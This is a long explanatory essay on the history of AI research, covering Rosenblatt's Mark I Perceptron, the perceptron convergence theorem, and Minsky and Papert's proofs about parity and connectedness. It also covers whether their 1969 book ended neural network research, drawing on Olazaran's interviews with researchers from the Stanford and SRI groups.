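# Why the history of AI research matters for judging current claims about AI: perceptrons, probabilistic reasoning and deep learning

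## What are perceptrons, symbolic AI, probabilistic reasoning and deep learning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that studies and builds machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, proving a theorem or holding a conversation. Researchers have worked under that name since the mid-1950s, and for most of that time they have disagreed about how to build such machines. People arguing about AI today often draw on the predictions, proofs, abandoned projects and surprises that came out of those disagreements. A sceptic may cite the perceptron, a learning machine that newspapers in 1958 greeted as the embryo of a conscious computer, while an enthusiast may cite the experts who dismissed neural networks, which came to dominate the field a few decades later. Judging either argument requires knowing what these machines were and how they worked.

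### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron is a small calculation, loosely modelled on a nerve cell. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a threshold θ:

output = 1 ("yes") if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

A positive weight makes its input count towards yes, and a negative weight makes it count against.

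Training means finding the weights from examples instead of choosing them by hand. Suppose a camera has only two pixels, left and right, each either lit (1) or dark (0). The neuron should output yes only when the left pixel is lit and the right one is dark, which is the simplest possible edge. The threshold is fixed at 0.5, and both weights start at 0. If the neuron wrongly outputs no, the training rule adds 1 to the weight of every lit pixel. If it wrongly outputs yes, the rule subtracts 1 from the weight of every lit pixel. The weights stay the same after a correct output.

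| Left, right | Weights before | Sum | Answer | Correct answer | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | no | yes | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | no | no | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | yes | no | 0, −1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 | no | no | 0, −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0 | no | yes | 1, −1 |

With weights of 1 and −1, the neuron classifies all four pictures correctly, and training stops. Training didn't require a definition of an edge, but people still had to supply the correct answers and choose the two pixels as inputs.

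A layer is a row of neurons that read the same inputs, each with its own weights. The outputs of one layer can serve as inputs to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* calls the neurons that receive the data input units, those that give the result output units, and any in between hidden units. Hidden units make training harder because the examples show the correct final output but not the correct output for each hidden unit. Backpropagation computes how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to the error, so that a program can adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This works only if a slight change in a weight produces a slight change in the output, so the units in such networks usually give graded numbers rather than a yes or no. Training repeats this adjustment a very large number of times. Deep learning means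 training networks with many layers in this way.

### The Mark I Perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to know how a brain could learn to recognise things when much of its wiring seems to be random. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" with sensory units that register a stimulus, association units that each respond to a scattered combination of sensory points, and response units that give the answer. In general, a perceptron adds up weighted evidence from simple feature detectors and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. It learns only the weights used in that final sum.

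The US Navy paid for most of this work. Its Office of Naval Research began supporting the project in July 1957 (Rosenblatt, 1958), and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center later helped with the hardware (Rosenblatt, 1961).

*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes that hardware, the Mark I, in detail. Its input came from a view camera with 400 light sensors, in a 20 by 20 grid, where the film would normally go. Each sensor registered only light or dark. Wires led from the sensors to 512 association units. Some wires counted in favour of switching a unit on and others against, and the unit came on when the balance passed a set threshold. An IBM 704 computer generated the wiring plan pseudo-randomly, to keep out any deliberate bias. So no engineer designed the features that the association units detected, and the machine did not learn them either.

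The machine learned how strongly each association unit, once on, should push its response unit towards yes or no. Each push was a voltage between −11 and +11, stored as the position of a potentiometer (a component like a volume knob) turned by a small electric motor. These 512 positions were the machine's entire memory. Each of eight response units added up the voltages that reached it and switched on if the total was high enough.

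To train the Mark I by error correction, an operator showed it a picture, noted which response units were wrong and flipped a switch for each of them. This sent a correcting voltage to the motors of the association units that were on, and the motors turned their knobs in the direction that reduced the error. The operator checked every few seconds until the response was correct. This is the procedure in the table above. It was slow because, even at full voltage, a knob turned at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute.

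Rosenblatt was interested in generalisation, meaning correct answers to pictures the machine had never seen. In the *Research Trends* article, he calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two answers, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify a shape from the training set with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities would settle at 0.887, and adding association units would bring them closer to 1.

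The Mark I perceptron had a short working life. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2022) used declassified documents to reconstruct how the US National Photographic Interpretation Center tried, from 1963 to 1966, to turn the perceptron into a tool for analysts who had more spy-satellite film than they could handle. The center then moved on to other systems, and the Mark I went to the Smithsonian in 1967.

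### Where a machine's competence comes from

Rosenblatt's perceptron learned by fitting weights to examples. Other researchers tried using rules written by people, or probabilities over variables that people had named. These approaches would lead to different programs for judging, for example, whether a patient with a cough has pneumonia.

In symbolic AI, programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules that people write. To build a program that diagnoses illness, for example, a programmer would interview doctors and write down rules such as "if the patient has a fever and the breathing crackles, suspect pneumonia", which the program would chain together. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the boldest statement of this approach in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds structures built from symbols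 and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. They hypothesised that such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. If they were right, anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on inspection to be a symbol system, and any large enough symbol system can be organised to be intelligent. They presented this as an empirical claim that could prove false.

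Probabilistic reasoning starts with variables that people have named and probabilities that describe how they are related. Suppose that 5 in 100 coughing patients have pneumonia, and that 80% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 20% of those without it. Out of 100 patients, 4 then have pneumonia and a fever, while 19 have a fever without pneumonia. A fever therefore raises the chance of pneumonia from 5% to 4 in 23, or about 17%. The probabilities may come from experts or hospital records, but each has a meaning that a doctor can check. AI researchers adopted this approach late. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the methods that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s used nothing from statistics or probability. Some rule-based programs attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but they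 computed it from arbitrary rules.

Connectionism is the approach in which networks of simple units learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, called weights. To build a diagnosis program this way, the programmer would collect thousands of old patient records with the final diagnosis attached and use them to train the network. The result might be more accurate than any rules a doctor could write down, but it would be harder to question, since no single weight stands for a known medical fact. Rosenblatt called his own position "connectionist" in 1958, in contrast to theories on which the brain stores coded images of what it has seen. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a first wave of connectionism in the 1950s and 1960s and a second in the 1980s, and treats it as an ingredient of the deep learning behind most of today's AI.

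*Learning to Play* (2026) traces symbolic AI to mathematical logic and connectionism to biology. These separate origins explain some of the heated disagreement between the two camps, whose members had different training and different ideas of what an explanation of intelligence would look like. The symbolic camp dominated for most of the later twentieth century, and *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) notes that the camp's outlook also shaped linguistics and the study of the mind.

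The boundaries between these approaches are blurred. Rosenblatt subtitled his 1958 paper "a probabilistic model", but he used probability to analyse a randomly wired machine that did not itself reason about probabilities. A current language model outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, but its competence comes from fitted weights. Some connectionists hold that the brain is a neural network that runs a symbol system, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls implementational connectionism. If they are right, Newell and Simon's hypothesis could still be true despite the success of neural networks.

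### From 1958 to 2026

The main events up to 2012 appear in Haigh's history for Communications of the ACM.

- 1958: Rosenblatt publishes the theory of the perceptron.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT publish *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can and cannot compute.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams show in *Nature* how backpropagation can train networks with hidden layers.
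- 1988: Judea Pearl, who had written a book on search methods, *Heuristics*, in 1984, publishes *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, the book that established Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables and arrows that represent a joint probability distribution) in AI.
- Around 1990: The market for expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, has collapsed, and the field is in an AI winter, a period in which funding and confidence fall sharply.
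- 2012: AlexNet, a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, beats every rival by a wide margin in the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
- 2017: Researchers at Google introduce the transformer, a network design in which each position in a text draws on other positions.
- 2026: The leading general-purpose AI systems are language models, very large transformers trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks.

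### Capability claims and benchmarks

A capability claim is a statement that a system, or a class of systems, can or cannot do some kind of task. It is easy to make one without specifying the system or the task. In *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt announced that there would soon be a machine able to identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". A few pages later he reported that the perceptron developed so far, if left to itself, ended up giving the same answer to every input. Two years later, Hay and colleagues wrote that the Mark I could sort patterns into classes unaided, but into classes "of its own forming", which need not be the ones anybody wanted. All three statements are about perceptrons learning without a teacher, but they differ in the version of the machine and in what counts as success.

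A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems or track one system over time. The early tests of the Mark I already had this form. In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, Murray (1961) trained the machine to respond to the letter X, then showed it X's mixed with nine other letters. It responded to every X, but also to 59% of the other letters. Murray got better results with simpler shapes, and better still by showing the machine each pattern in four positions before it responded, which in one experiment cut false alarms from 27% to 3%. In a later test, the machine picked out a ship against a cluttered background in 20 of 24 trials.

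Despite that last score, the Mark I could not find ships in aerial photographs. As Murray explained, its 400 sensors, which did not register shades of grey, would have turned an ordinary photograph into a jumble of black spots, so the laboratory traced the ship from a photograph, filled in the outline and used the silhouette. A benchmark score is evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, and using it to support a capability claim requires a further argument that the real task is similar enough.

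Expecting a new claim about AI to turn out like an old one is reasonable only if the two cases are alike in whatever produced the old outcome. The boom of the 1980s was in hand-written rules, while today's systems are trained networks. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that the builders of these networks until recently preferred to call their work machine learning, partly because the AI winter had given "AI" a bad name. A forecast that investors will lose heart again may still draw on the 1980s, since investors may behave much the same whatever the technology. The 1980s are much weaker evidence about what today's systems will be able to do. Some past doubts also proved wrong. Haigh describes neural networks as an old, discredited idea to computer scientists of the late 1970s and an exciting new one to those of the mid-1990s. A proof about perceptrons, however, still holds for every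 machine that satisfies its assumptions, so anyone who cites the 1969 book Perceptrons against a present-day system has to know exactly what those assumptions were.

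## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons?

By the early 1960s mathematicians had a theorem about how perceptrons learn, but no account of which yes/no questions a perceptron could answer even with the best possible weights. Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that they could find nothing on this in the large literature on perceptrons. Their paper contains early versions of the theorems on parity and connectedness that made their 1969 book famous.

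### The learning rule and the convergence theorem

A perceptron's feature detectors turn each picture into a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_m), and the machine computes the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_mx_m. An extra input that always equals 1 can replace the threshold, because its weight then plays the part of −θ. The machine answers yes if w·x > 0. Let y be +1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The weights start at zero. After each mistake, the rule from the two-pixel example, which now adjusts the threshold too, changes them as follows:

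w ← w + yx.

The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the rule eventually stops making mistakes if some weights w* separate the examples with room to spare, meaning that for some ρ > 0, y(w*·x) ≥ ρ for every example. If no example is longer than R, where the length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries, the rule makes at most R²‖w*‖²/ρ² mistakes, whatever order the examples come in and however often they repeat.

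The proof bounds w*·w from below and ‖w‖ from above. Each correction raises w*·w by y(w*·x), which is at least ρ, so after M corrections w*·w is at least Mρ. Each correction also adds 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖² to ‖w‖². The first term is zero or negative because the machine had just made a mistake, so ‖w‖² rises by at most R² each time, and after M corrections ‖w‖ is at most R√M. Since w*·w cannot exceed ‖w*‖‖w‖, it follows that Mρ ≤ ‖w*‖R√M, and solving for M gives the bound.

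For the two-pixel edge detector, weights of 2 and −2 on the pixels and −1 on the constant input separate the four pictures with ρ = 1. Here R² = 3 and ‖w*‖² = 9, so the theorem's upper bound is 27 mistakes. If the pictures come in the order of the earlier table, the actual number is two.

*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits this kind of bound to Novikoff in 1962, while *Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (2011) credits the theorem to Rosenblatt, Block and Novikoff. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) still uses the bound in a new learning algorithm, which relies on the number of weights not appearing in the bound.

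The theorem does not establish whether separating weights exist. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) also argued that a promise of eventual success is "vacuous", because a real machine has only finitely many weight settings and could find the right one by trying them all. The learning time is what matters. In the bound above, it depends on how small ρ is compared with the weights, and for some tasks the ratio is so small that learning would take impractically long.

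### The order of a predicate

To ask what a perceptron can compute, Minsky and Papert began with a finite set R of points, the retina. A figure X is the set of points that are lit, and a predicate ψ is a yes/no question about figures, such as "is X in one piece?". Each feature detector φ is itself a small predicate. Its support is the smallest set of points that settles its answer. A perceptron computes ψ if there are weights α and a threshold θ such that, for every figure X,

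ψ(X) = 1 exactly when ∑ α_φ φ(X) > θ.

The order of ψ is the smallest k for which this is possible with detectors whose supports contain at most k points each.

This definition limits only how many points each detector can read. A perceptron may have any number of detectors, each detector may compute any function of its k points, and the weights may be any real numbers. If a predicate has order 50, a perceptron whose detectors each read at most 49 points cannot compute it, however it is trained and however much hardware it uses.

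Some predicates have a lower order than one might guess. "At least M points are lit" has order 1, because the machine only has to count. "Exactly M points are lit" has order 2, because if s is the number of lit points, −(s − M)² is greater than −1 only when s = M, and s² expands into products of two points. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure is convex if no two lit points have a dark midpoint, and one detector can check each pair and its midpoint. "X is the perimeter of a complete circle" has order at most 4, because three points fix a circle and a fourth can be tested against it.

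Minsky and Papert warned against reading much practical promise into these constructions. The number of detectors grows like |R|^k, where |R| is the number of points. With k = 4 and the Mark I's 400 sensors, that is about 26 billion detectors, while the machine had only 512 association units. A slight change in the definition of the pattern can also make a construction fail.

Combining two conditions of low order can also produce one of high order. Suppose the retina is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C. "A has more lit points than C" and "B has more lit points than C" both have order 1. But the order of "A and B each have more lit points than C" grows without limit as the retina grows. *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons* later proved a more general result that implies this one.

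### XOR

The exclusive-or of two points is the question whether exactly one of them is lit. Suppose that a perceptron of order 1, with one weight per point, could answer it. The four possible pictures impose four conditions:

- Both dark: 0 ≤ θ.
- Only the first lit: w₁ > θ.
- Only the second lit: w₂ > θ.
- Both lit: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No such weights exist, so the learning rule would keep adjusting the weights forever. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives essentially this proof and cautions that it does not show that multilayer networks are impossible.

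Minsky and Papert worked through the opposite of XOR, the question of whether two points are alike, and called it a "simple, almost trivial example". They spent time on it because it allows a second proof that extends to larger problems. Swapping the two points never changes the right answer, so if the weights w₁ and w₂ worked, then w₂ and w₁ would work too, and so would their average γ = (w₁ + w₂)/2 on both points. The machine's sum would then be γs, where s is the number of lit points. For XOR, γs − θ would have to be at most zero at s = 0, positive at s = 1 and at most zero again at s = 2, which is impossible because a linear function of s can't rise and then fall.

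### Parity

Parity is the problem of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, and XOR is the case with two points. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on n points has order n, which means that at least one detector has to read the entire retina.

Their proof first simplifies the detectors. A mask is a detector that outputs 1 when every point in a chosen set is lit and 0 otherwise, so its output is a product such as x₁x₃x₇. Any detector on k points equals a weighted sum of masks on at most k points. For example, "the first is lit and the second is dark" is x₁(1 − x₂) = x₁ − x₁x₂. So if a perceptron with detectors on at most k points computes parity, a perceptron with masks on at most k points does too.

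Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are lit, so each of the n! shuffles turns a correct set of weights into another correct set. All of these perceptrons give a sum above θ for an odd figure and a sum of at most θ for an even one, so a perceptron with the average of their weights does too. In this averaged perceptron, all masks of the same size j have the same weight, β_j.

A figure with s lit points contains s(s − 1)⋯(s − j + 1)/j! masks of size j, which is a polynomial of degree j in s, so the whole weighted sum is a polynomial P(s) of degree at most k. For the machine to compute parity, P(s) − θ must be at most zero at s = 0, positive at s = 1, at most zero at s = 2, and so on up to s = n. Raising θ slightly makes all the inequalities strict, so the polynomial must cross zero between each whole number and the next, n times in all. A polynomial with n roots has degree at least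 n, so k is at least n. A single detector that reads all n points can compute parity, so the order is exactly n.

A quicker argument rests on a fact that a textbook chapter, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, checks by computer for four points. If a detector ignores at least one point, each even figure can be paired with the odd figure that differs from it only at that point. The detector gives the same answer to both, so its answers have the same total over all even figures as over all odd ones. If every detector ignores some point, the perceptron's weighted sums must also have equal totals over the two classes. But a perceptron that computes parity has a sum above θ for every odd figure and at most θ for every even one, and since there are equally many of each, the totals cannot be equal.

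For the Mark I, this means that at least one association unit would have needed to depend on all 400 sensors. The proof does not involve learning. Without such a unit, suitable weights do not exist, so no improved training procedure could find them.

### The size of the weights

Suppose now that the machine does have detectors of every size. For three points, the expression

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

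equals 1 for odd figures and 0 for even ones. With more points the pattern continues, and masks of size j need weights of 2^(j−1) with alternating signs. Minsky and Papert proved that no choice of weights on masks does substantially better. If the sum is to exceed 2 for every odd figure and fall below 0 for every even one, the average weight on masks of size j must be larger than 2^j, ignoring its sign.

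For 20 points that is already more than a million, and for 400 points it is about 10¹²⁰. The Mark I stored its weights as voltages between −11 and +11, so if its association units had been masks, the gap between a yes and a no would have had to be smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹ volts. A learning rule that moves a weight one step at a time would need at least 2^n showings of the fully lit figure to build up the largest weight. Storing the weights would also take more memory than storing a list of all the even figures.

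The machine needs all 2^n − 1 masks to compute parity. Suppose the mask on some set A were missing. For figures that lie inside A, masks reaching outside A never switch on, so the machine would be computing parity on A using only masks smaller than A, which is impossible by the order theorem.

These results depend on the choice of masks as detectors, because a detector that computes parity directly needs a weight of only 1. Minsky and Papert granted in *Perceptrons* that adjusting weights can work well when the detectors suit the problem, and gave Arthur Samuel's checkers program as an example. They objected to giving a high-order problem to a machine whose detectors nobody had chosen for that problem.

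Minsky and Papert offered beliefs, not proofs, about how often real problems resemble parity. In the book's introduction, they wrote that they believed their examples of enormous weights were "typical rather than exceptional". But *Linear Separation and Learning* (Minsky and Papert, 1968), a reprint of the book's twelfth chapter, describes how parity affects the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the same label as the most similar case in memory. Changing one point always flips the parity, so the most similar remembered case tends to have the wrong label, and the method can do worse than chance. They called this example "pathological" and expected the method to do well in many real situations. Learners that work well elsewhere can fail on parity, so a failure on it is weak evidence about how a machine would handle, say, printed letters.

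### Connectedness

Connectedness seems more like a property that a machine built to see should be able to recognize. A figure on a grid of squares is connected if you can get from any of its lit squares to any other by moving between lit squares that share an edge. Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons of any fixed order can't recognize connectedness once the retina is large enough.

Minsky and Papert built a family of striped figures in which testing connectedness reduces to counting. Each figure has 2m + 1 rows of squares. Every square in the odd-numbered rows is lit, and squares in the m rows between them may be lit or unlit. The figure is connected exactly when each of these m rows contains at least one lit square, which joins the full rows above and below it.

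A small case shows why pairs of points are not enough. Suppose there are three gap rows of four squares each. One figure has 4, 1 and 1 lit squares in its gap rows, and another has 3, 3 and 0. Both figures have 6 lit squares in the gap rows, 6 pairs within the same row and 9 pairs in different rows. Shuffling squares within a gap row, or exchanging gap rows, never changes whether the figure is connected, so the averaging argument applies, and an averaged order-2 perceptron can use only those three counts. It must therefore give both figures the same answer, although only the first is connected.

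In the general proof, each gap row is 4m² squares long. Averaging the sum of an order-k perceptron over all rearrangements of the squares within each gap row gives a polynomial of degree at most k in the numbers of lit squares in the m rows. Let t run through 0, 1, 2, …, 2m, and light (t − (2i − 1))² squares in gap row i. When t is odd, one gap row is empty, so the figure is disconnected. When t is even, every gap row has a lit square, so the figure is connected. As a function of t, the polynomial has degree at most 2k and must change sign 2m times, so k is at least m.

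The figure occupies roughly 8m³ squares, so the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of |R|. Minsky and Papert suspected this bound was too low, and a note added before the paper was printed raised it to about the square root of |R| in the plane. On a square grid, the order therefore grows at least in proportion to the side length. On a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up, they obtained a bound of |R|/12 for a suitable family of grids. This fits the example in the introduction to *Perceptrons*, where a perceptron for connectedness on a torus of 100 by 100 squares needs detectors that each read "many hundreds of points".

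Complexity theorists still study the order of a predicate, which they now call its threshold degree, the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the right answer. *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013) cites the cube-root bound as seminal work, and *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) uses what it calls the Minsky–Papert function.

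A different restriction leads to an even simpler proof. In a diameter-limited perceptron, a detector may read any number of points as long as they all lie within a small region. The proof uses a figure with three long parallel bars. At each end, a link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is disconnected, and if both go to the bottom bar, the top bar is disconnected. If the links go to different bars, the whole figure is connected. When both links start at the top, moving the left one to the bottom connects the figure, so it must raise the machine's sum above the threshold. Only detectors near the left end can contribute to this rise. Moving the right link instead must also raise the sum above the threshold, and only detectors near the right end can contribute. Moving both links adds the two rises, so the sum is even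 further above the threshold and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

By the same reasoning, a diameter-limited perceptron cannot tell whether a picture contains exactly one black point. If one point is enough to push the sum over the threshold, a second point far away raises the sum further, so the machine accepts that picture too. Yet it can do some tasks that seem harder. It can recognise triangles anywhere on the retina by counting corners and rejecting any picture with loose line ends. It can also find the number of pieces minus the number of holes by counting the black squares, subtracting the pairs of adjacent black squares and adding the fully black two-by-two blocks.

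All of these proofs assume that a perceptron must give the right answer for every possible figure. They do not limit how often it could be right about the pictures it is likely to be given, few of which would be stripes with a single missing bridge.

### Why a serial program does both tasks easily

An ordinary program computes parity by starting with the answer "even", going through the points one at a time and reversing the answer at each lit point. It only has to store its place in the list and the current answer, which takes a single bit.

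To test whether a figure is connected, Minsky and Papert gave a program that stores only two positions. It scans the grid in a fixed order. Whenever it enters the figure from a dark square, it pauses the scan and follows the figure's edge. If the edge leads to a square that comes earlier in the scan, this part belongs to a piece already found, and the scan resumes. If the program returns to its starting point without meeting an earlier square, it has found a new piece, and the figure is disconnected. Besides the picture itself, the program needs a little over 2 log₂|R| bits of memory, where |R| is the number of squares in the grid. For a 100 by 100 grid, that is about 27 bits.

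The program can use the result of one step to decide what to do next. A perceptron's detectors work independently, and the perceptron only takes a weighted sum of their answers. Minsky and Papert thought it "intuitively clear" that a finite-order machine cannot recognize connectedness, because connectedness has "an inherently serial character", and they extended the remark to parity. This is their interpretation of the theorems, and another part of the same paper shows that it goes too far for parity.

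### What they believed about machines with more layers

That part deals with a design by A. Gamba in which each detector is itself an order-1 perceptron and may read the whole retina. In today's terms, it is a network with one hidden layer. Minsky and Papert showed that such a machine computes parity in parallel, with about as many hidden units as there are points. So two years before the book came out, they had published a layered network that solves parity, and therefore XOR. Parity needs intermediate results, which a second layer can supply as well as a serial program can.

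Minsky and Papert's methods did not carry over to this machine with hidden units. Their arguments from order do not apply when every hidden unit may read every point, and they found no way to apply the averaging to the weights inside the hidden units. They admitted that they did not understand such machines very well. They were still "quite certain", though they gave no proof, that the deeper geometric properties remained out of reach, and they conjectured that connectedness would take nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves that can be drawn on the retina.

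The book's most quoted passage comes from its closing discussion, and Quotewise, a collection of quotations, reproduces it at length. Minsky and Papert list the perceptron's attractions, among them its linearity and its learning theorem, and see no reason to suppose that any of these carry over to a version with many layers. They call it "an important research problem" to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They add that somebody may discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason for the failure to find one.

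O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, quoted the eight words about sterility without the rest of the sentence and called them "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The judgment was wrong, since many-layered networks are the basis of today's leading AI systems. But Minsky and Papert labelled it as a hunch and invited others to test it. Still, it was more than a passing remark, given how certain they had sounded in 1967.

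The book also contains other opinions that no theorem supports. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert wrote that most of the literature on perceptrons was "without scientific value", and that the results of hundreds of projects had been "generally disappointing", with machines that did well on very simple problems but got worse rapidly as the problems got harder. This may have been a fair summary of the experiments, but the introduction reports no measurements to support it.

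### Why "perceptrons cannot do XOR" is a poor summary

Lehigh University's exhibition page *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* gives XOR as a primary example of the flaws that the book identified. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* misstates this example, reporting that a simple perceptron could not compute "x OR y". A simple perceptron can compute OR by testing whether x₁ + x₂ > 0.

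XOR is impossible only for a perceptron of order 1. Adding one detector that reads both points solves the problem, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is positive when exactly one point is lit and zero otherwise. Rosenblatt's association units each combined several sensors, so the XOR argument alone did not show a limit on machines like his. The serious results concern tasks that require a higher order as the picture gets larger, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) rightly names parity and connectivity as central to the book.

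*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a more careful account, usefully contrasts what the two men proved about single-layer perceptrons with what people came to believe about all neural networks, but it overstates one of their theorems. It says that if a predicate of bounded order is unaffected by symmetries that can carry any point to any other, it can depend only on the number of lit points. Minsky and Papert proved this only for order 1. Convexity is a counterexample at order 3, because sliding a figure across the retina does not change whether it is convex, yet two figures with the same number of lit points can differ in convexity.

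The book's main theorems don't cover neural networks in general, only machines with one layer of learned weights on top of detectors that are fixed in advance and limited in what they may read. Minsky and Papert explained that without some such limit there is little to prove, because a single detector could compute the whole predicate. They chose the perceptron as a simple starting point for a theory of parallel computation. They also pointed out, in another passage that Quotewise reproduces, that "a universal computer could be built entirely out of linear threshold modules". A network with enough of these units, wired correctly, can therefore run the serial programs for parity and connectedness.

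## Did their book end research on neural networks?

Short histories of AI often tell a simple story in which Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron, Minsky and Papert proved that it could not do much, funding agencies moved their money to symbolic AI, and neural networks disappeared until the 1980s. Papert made fun of this story in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, available on the website Daily Papert. He wrote that the standard history had given him a part in a romance, which he retold as a fairy tale about two sisters born to the science of cybernetics.

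The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, tested the story against documents and interviews with people on both sides. If the book ended the research, several groups should have been working on neural networks in 1969 and stopped soon afterwards. Three American groups had built large learning machines in the early 1960s, led by Rosenblatt at Cornell, Bernard Widrow at Stanford University and Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). By 1969 only Rosenblatt was still working on neural networks.

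### Why the two Stanford groups gave up

Widrow's group built its machines from "adalines", artificial neurons with adjustable weights. In one version of its larger machine, the Madaline, five adalines received the same input and a fixed circuit took a majority vote of their outputs. If the right answer was yes but three adalines output no, changing one of those outputs was enough to correct the result, so the training rule adjusted only whichever of the three was closest to switching to yes.

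This worked because the voting circuit never changed, so the group always knew how an adaline should have voted. Once the second layer had adjustable weights too, they could no longer tell which weights had caused a mistake. Widrow tried adjusting the first layer, and the second only when no change in the first would help. That worked in small experiments, with three adalines feeding a fourth, but the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

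Meanwhile, the rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised for training a single adaline was succeeding in other applications. An antenna that used it could learn to ignore a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories put adaptive filters into modems and devices that remove the echo from long-distance calls. Widrow implied that he moved toward this work because it was succeeding while the other line of work was failing.

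Widrow dated the change to Hoff's departure for Intel, which he placed in 1965 or 1966. He must be off by a couple of years, because Intel was founded in 1968. But the group published its work on antennas in 1967, and even the corrected date for Hoff's departure is earlier than the book.

The SRI group had taken up neural networks after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959, looking for engineers who could make better adjustable weights. With money from the US Army, it built Minos, which stored 6,600 weights in magnetic cores, about thirteen times as many as the Mark I had. The results were modest. In one test, which ended when the projector broke, the group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols from 15 categories. After 75 passes, the machine still made about five mistakes per pass on the same slides it was learning from.

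Minos, like the Madaline, had a fixed majority vote as its second layer. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in 1965 that nobody had an efficient way to train both layers at once. "Everybody was aware of that problem", Rosen recalled. When the Army's money ran out, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. By 1966 the group was planning Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs.

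So the book cannot explain why either group stopped. Minsky's criticism could still have played a part, because he had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. In a 1961 survey of AI, he wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts. He later consulted for SRI. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had hurt the field by the mid-1960s. Rosen also remembered needing up to two years to get funding for Shakey, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

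The builders of these machines already knew about the limits before the book appeared, though. J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain the weakness of one-layer networks in a 1961 review, and added that nobody knew how to teach the intermediate layers. A year later Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems, including training the earlier layers and separating a figure from its background, which he counted among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

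Minsky gave two accounts. In 1981 he told the New Yorker writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". But he told Olazaran that "the perceptron project was really dead" by the time SRI changed direction in the mid-1960s. The dates fit the second account much better.

### Rosenblatt's money

Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons when the book came out. Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, remembered hardware filling a large room and plans for a machine called Tobermory, after a cat in a Saki short story. The machine was meant to see a mouse run past, hear it squeak and identify it aloud.

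Rosenblatt never found the money to work on the scale he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who helped fund AI research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the Navy could offer about $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. Rosenblatt failed to get that much from ARPA or the National Science Foundation, and Denicoff was certain that this happened "well before" the book. He thought Rosenblatt failed because he promised scientific results rather than practical applications.

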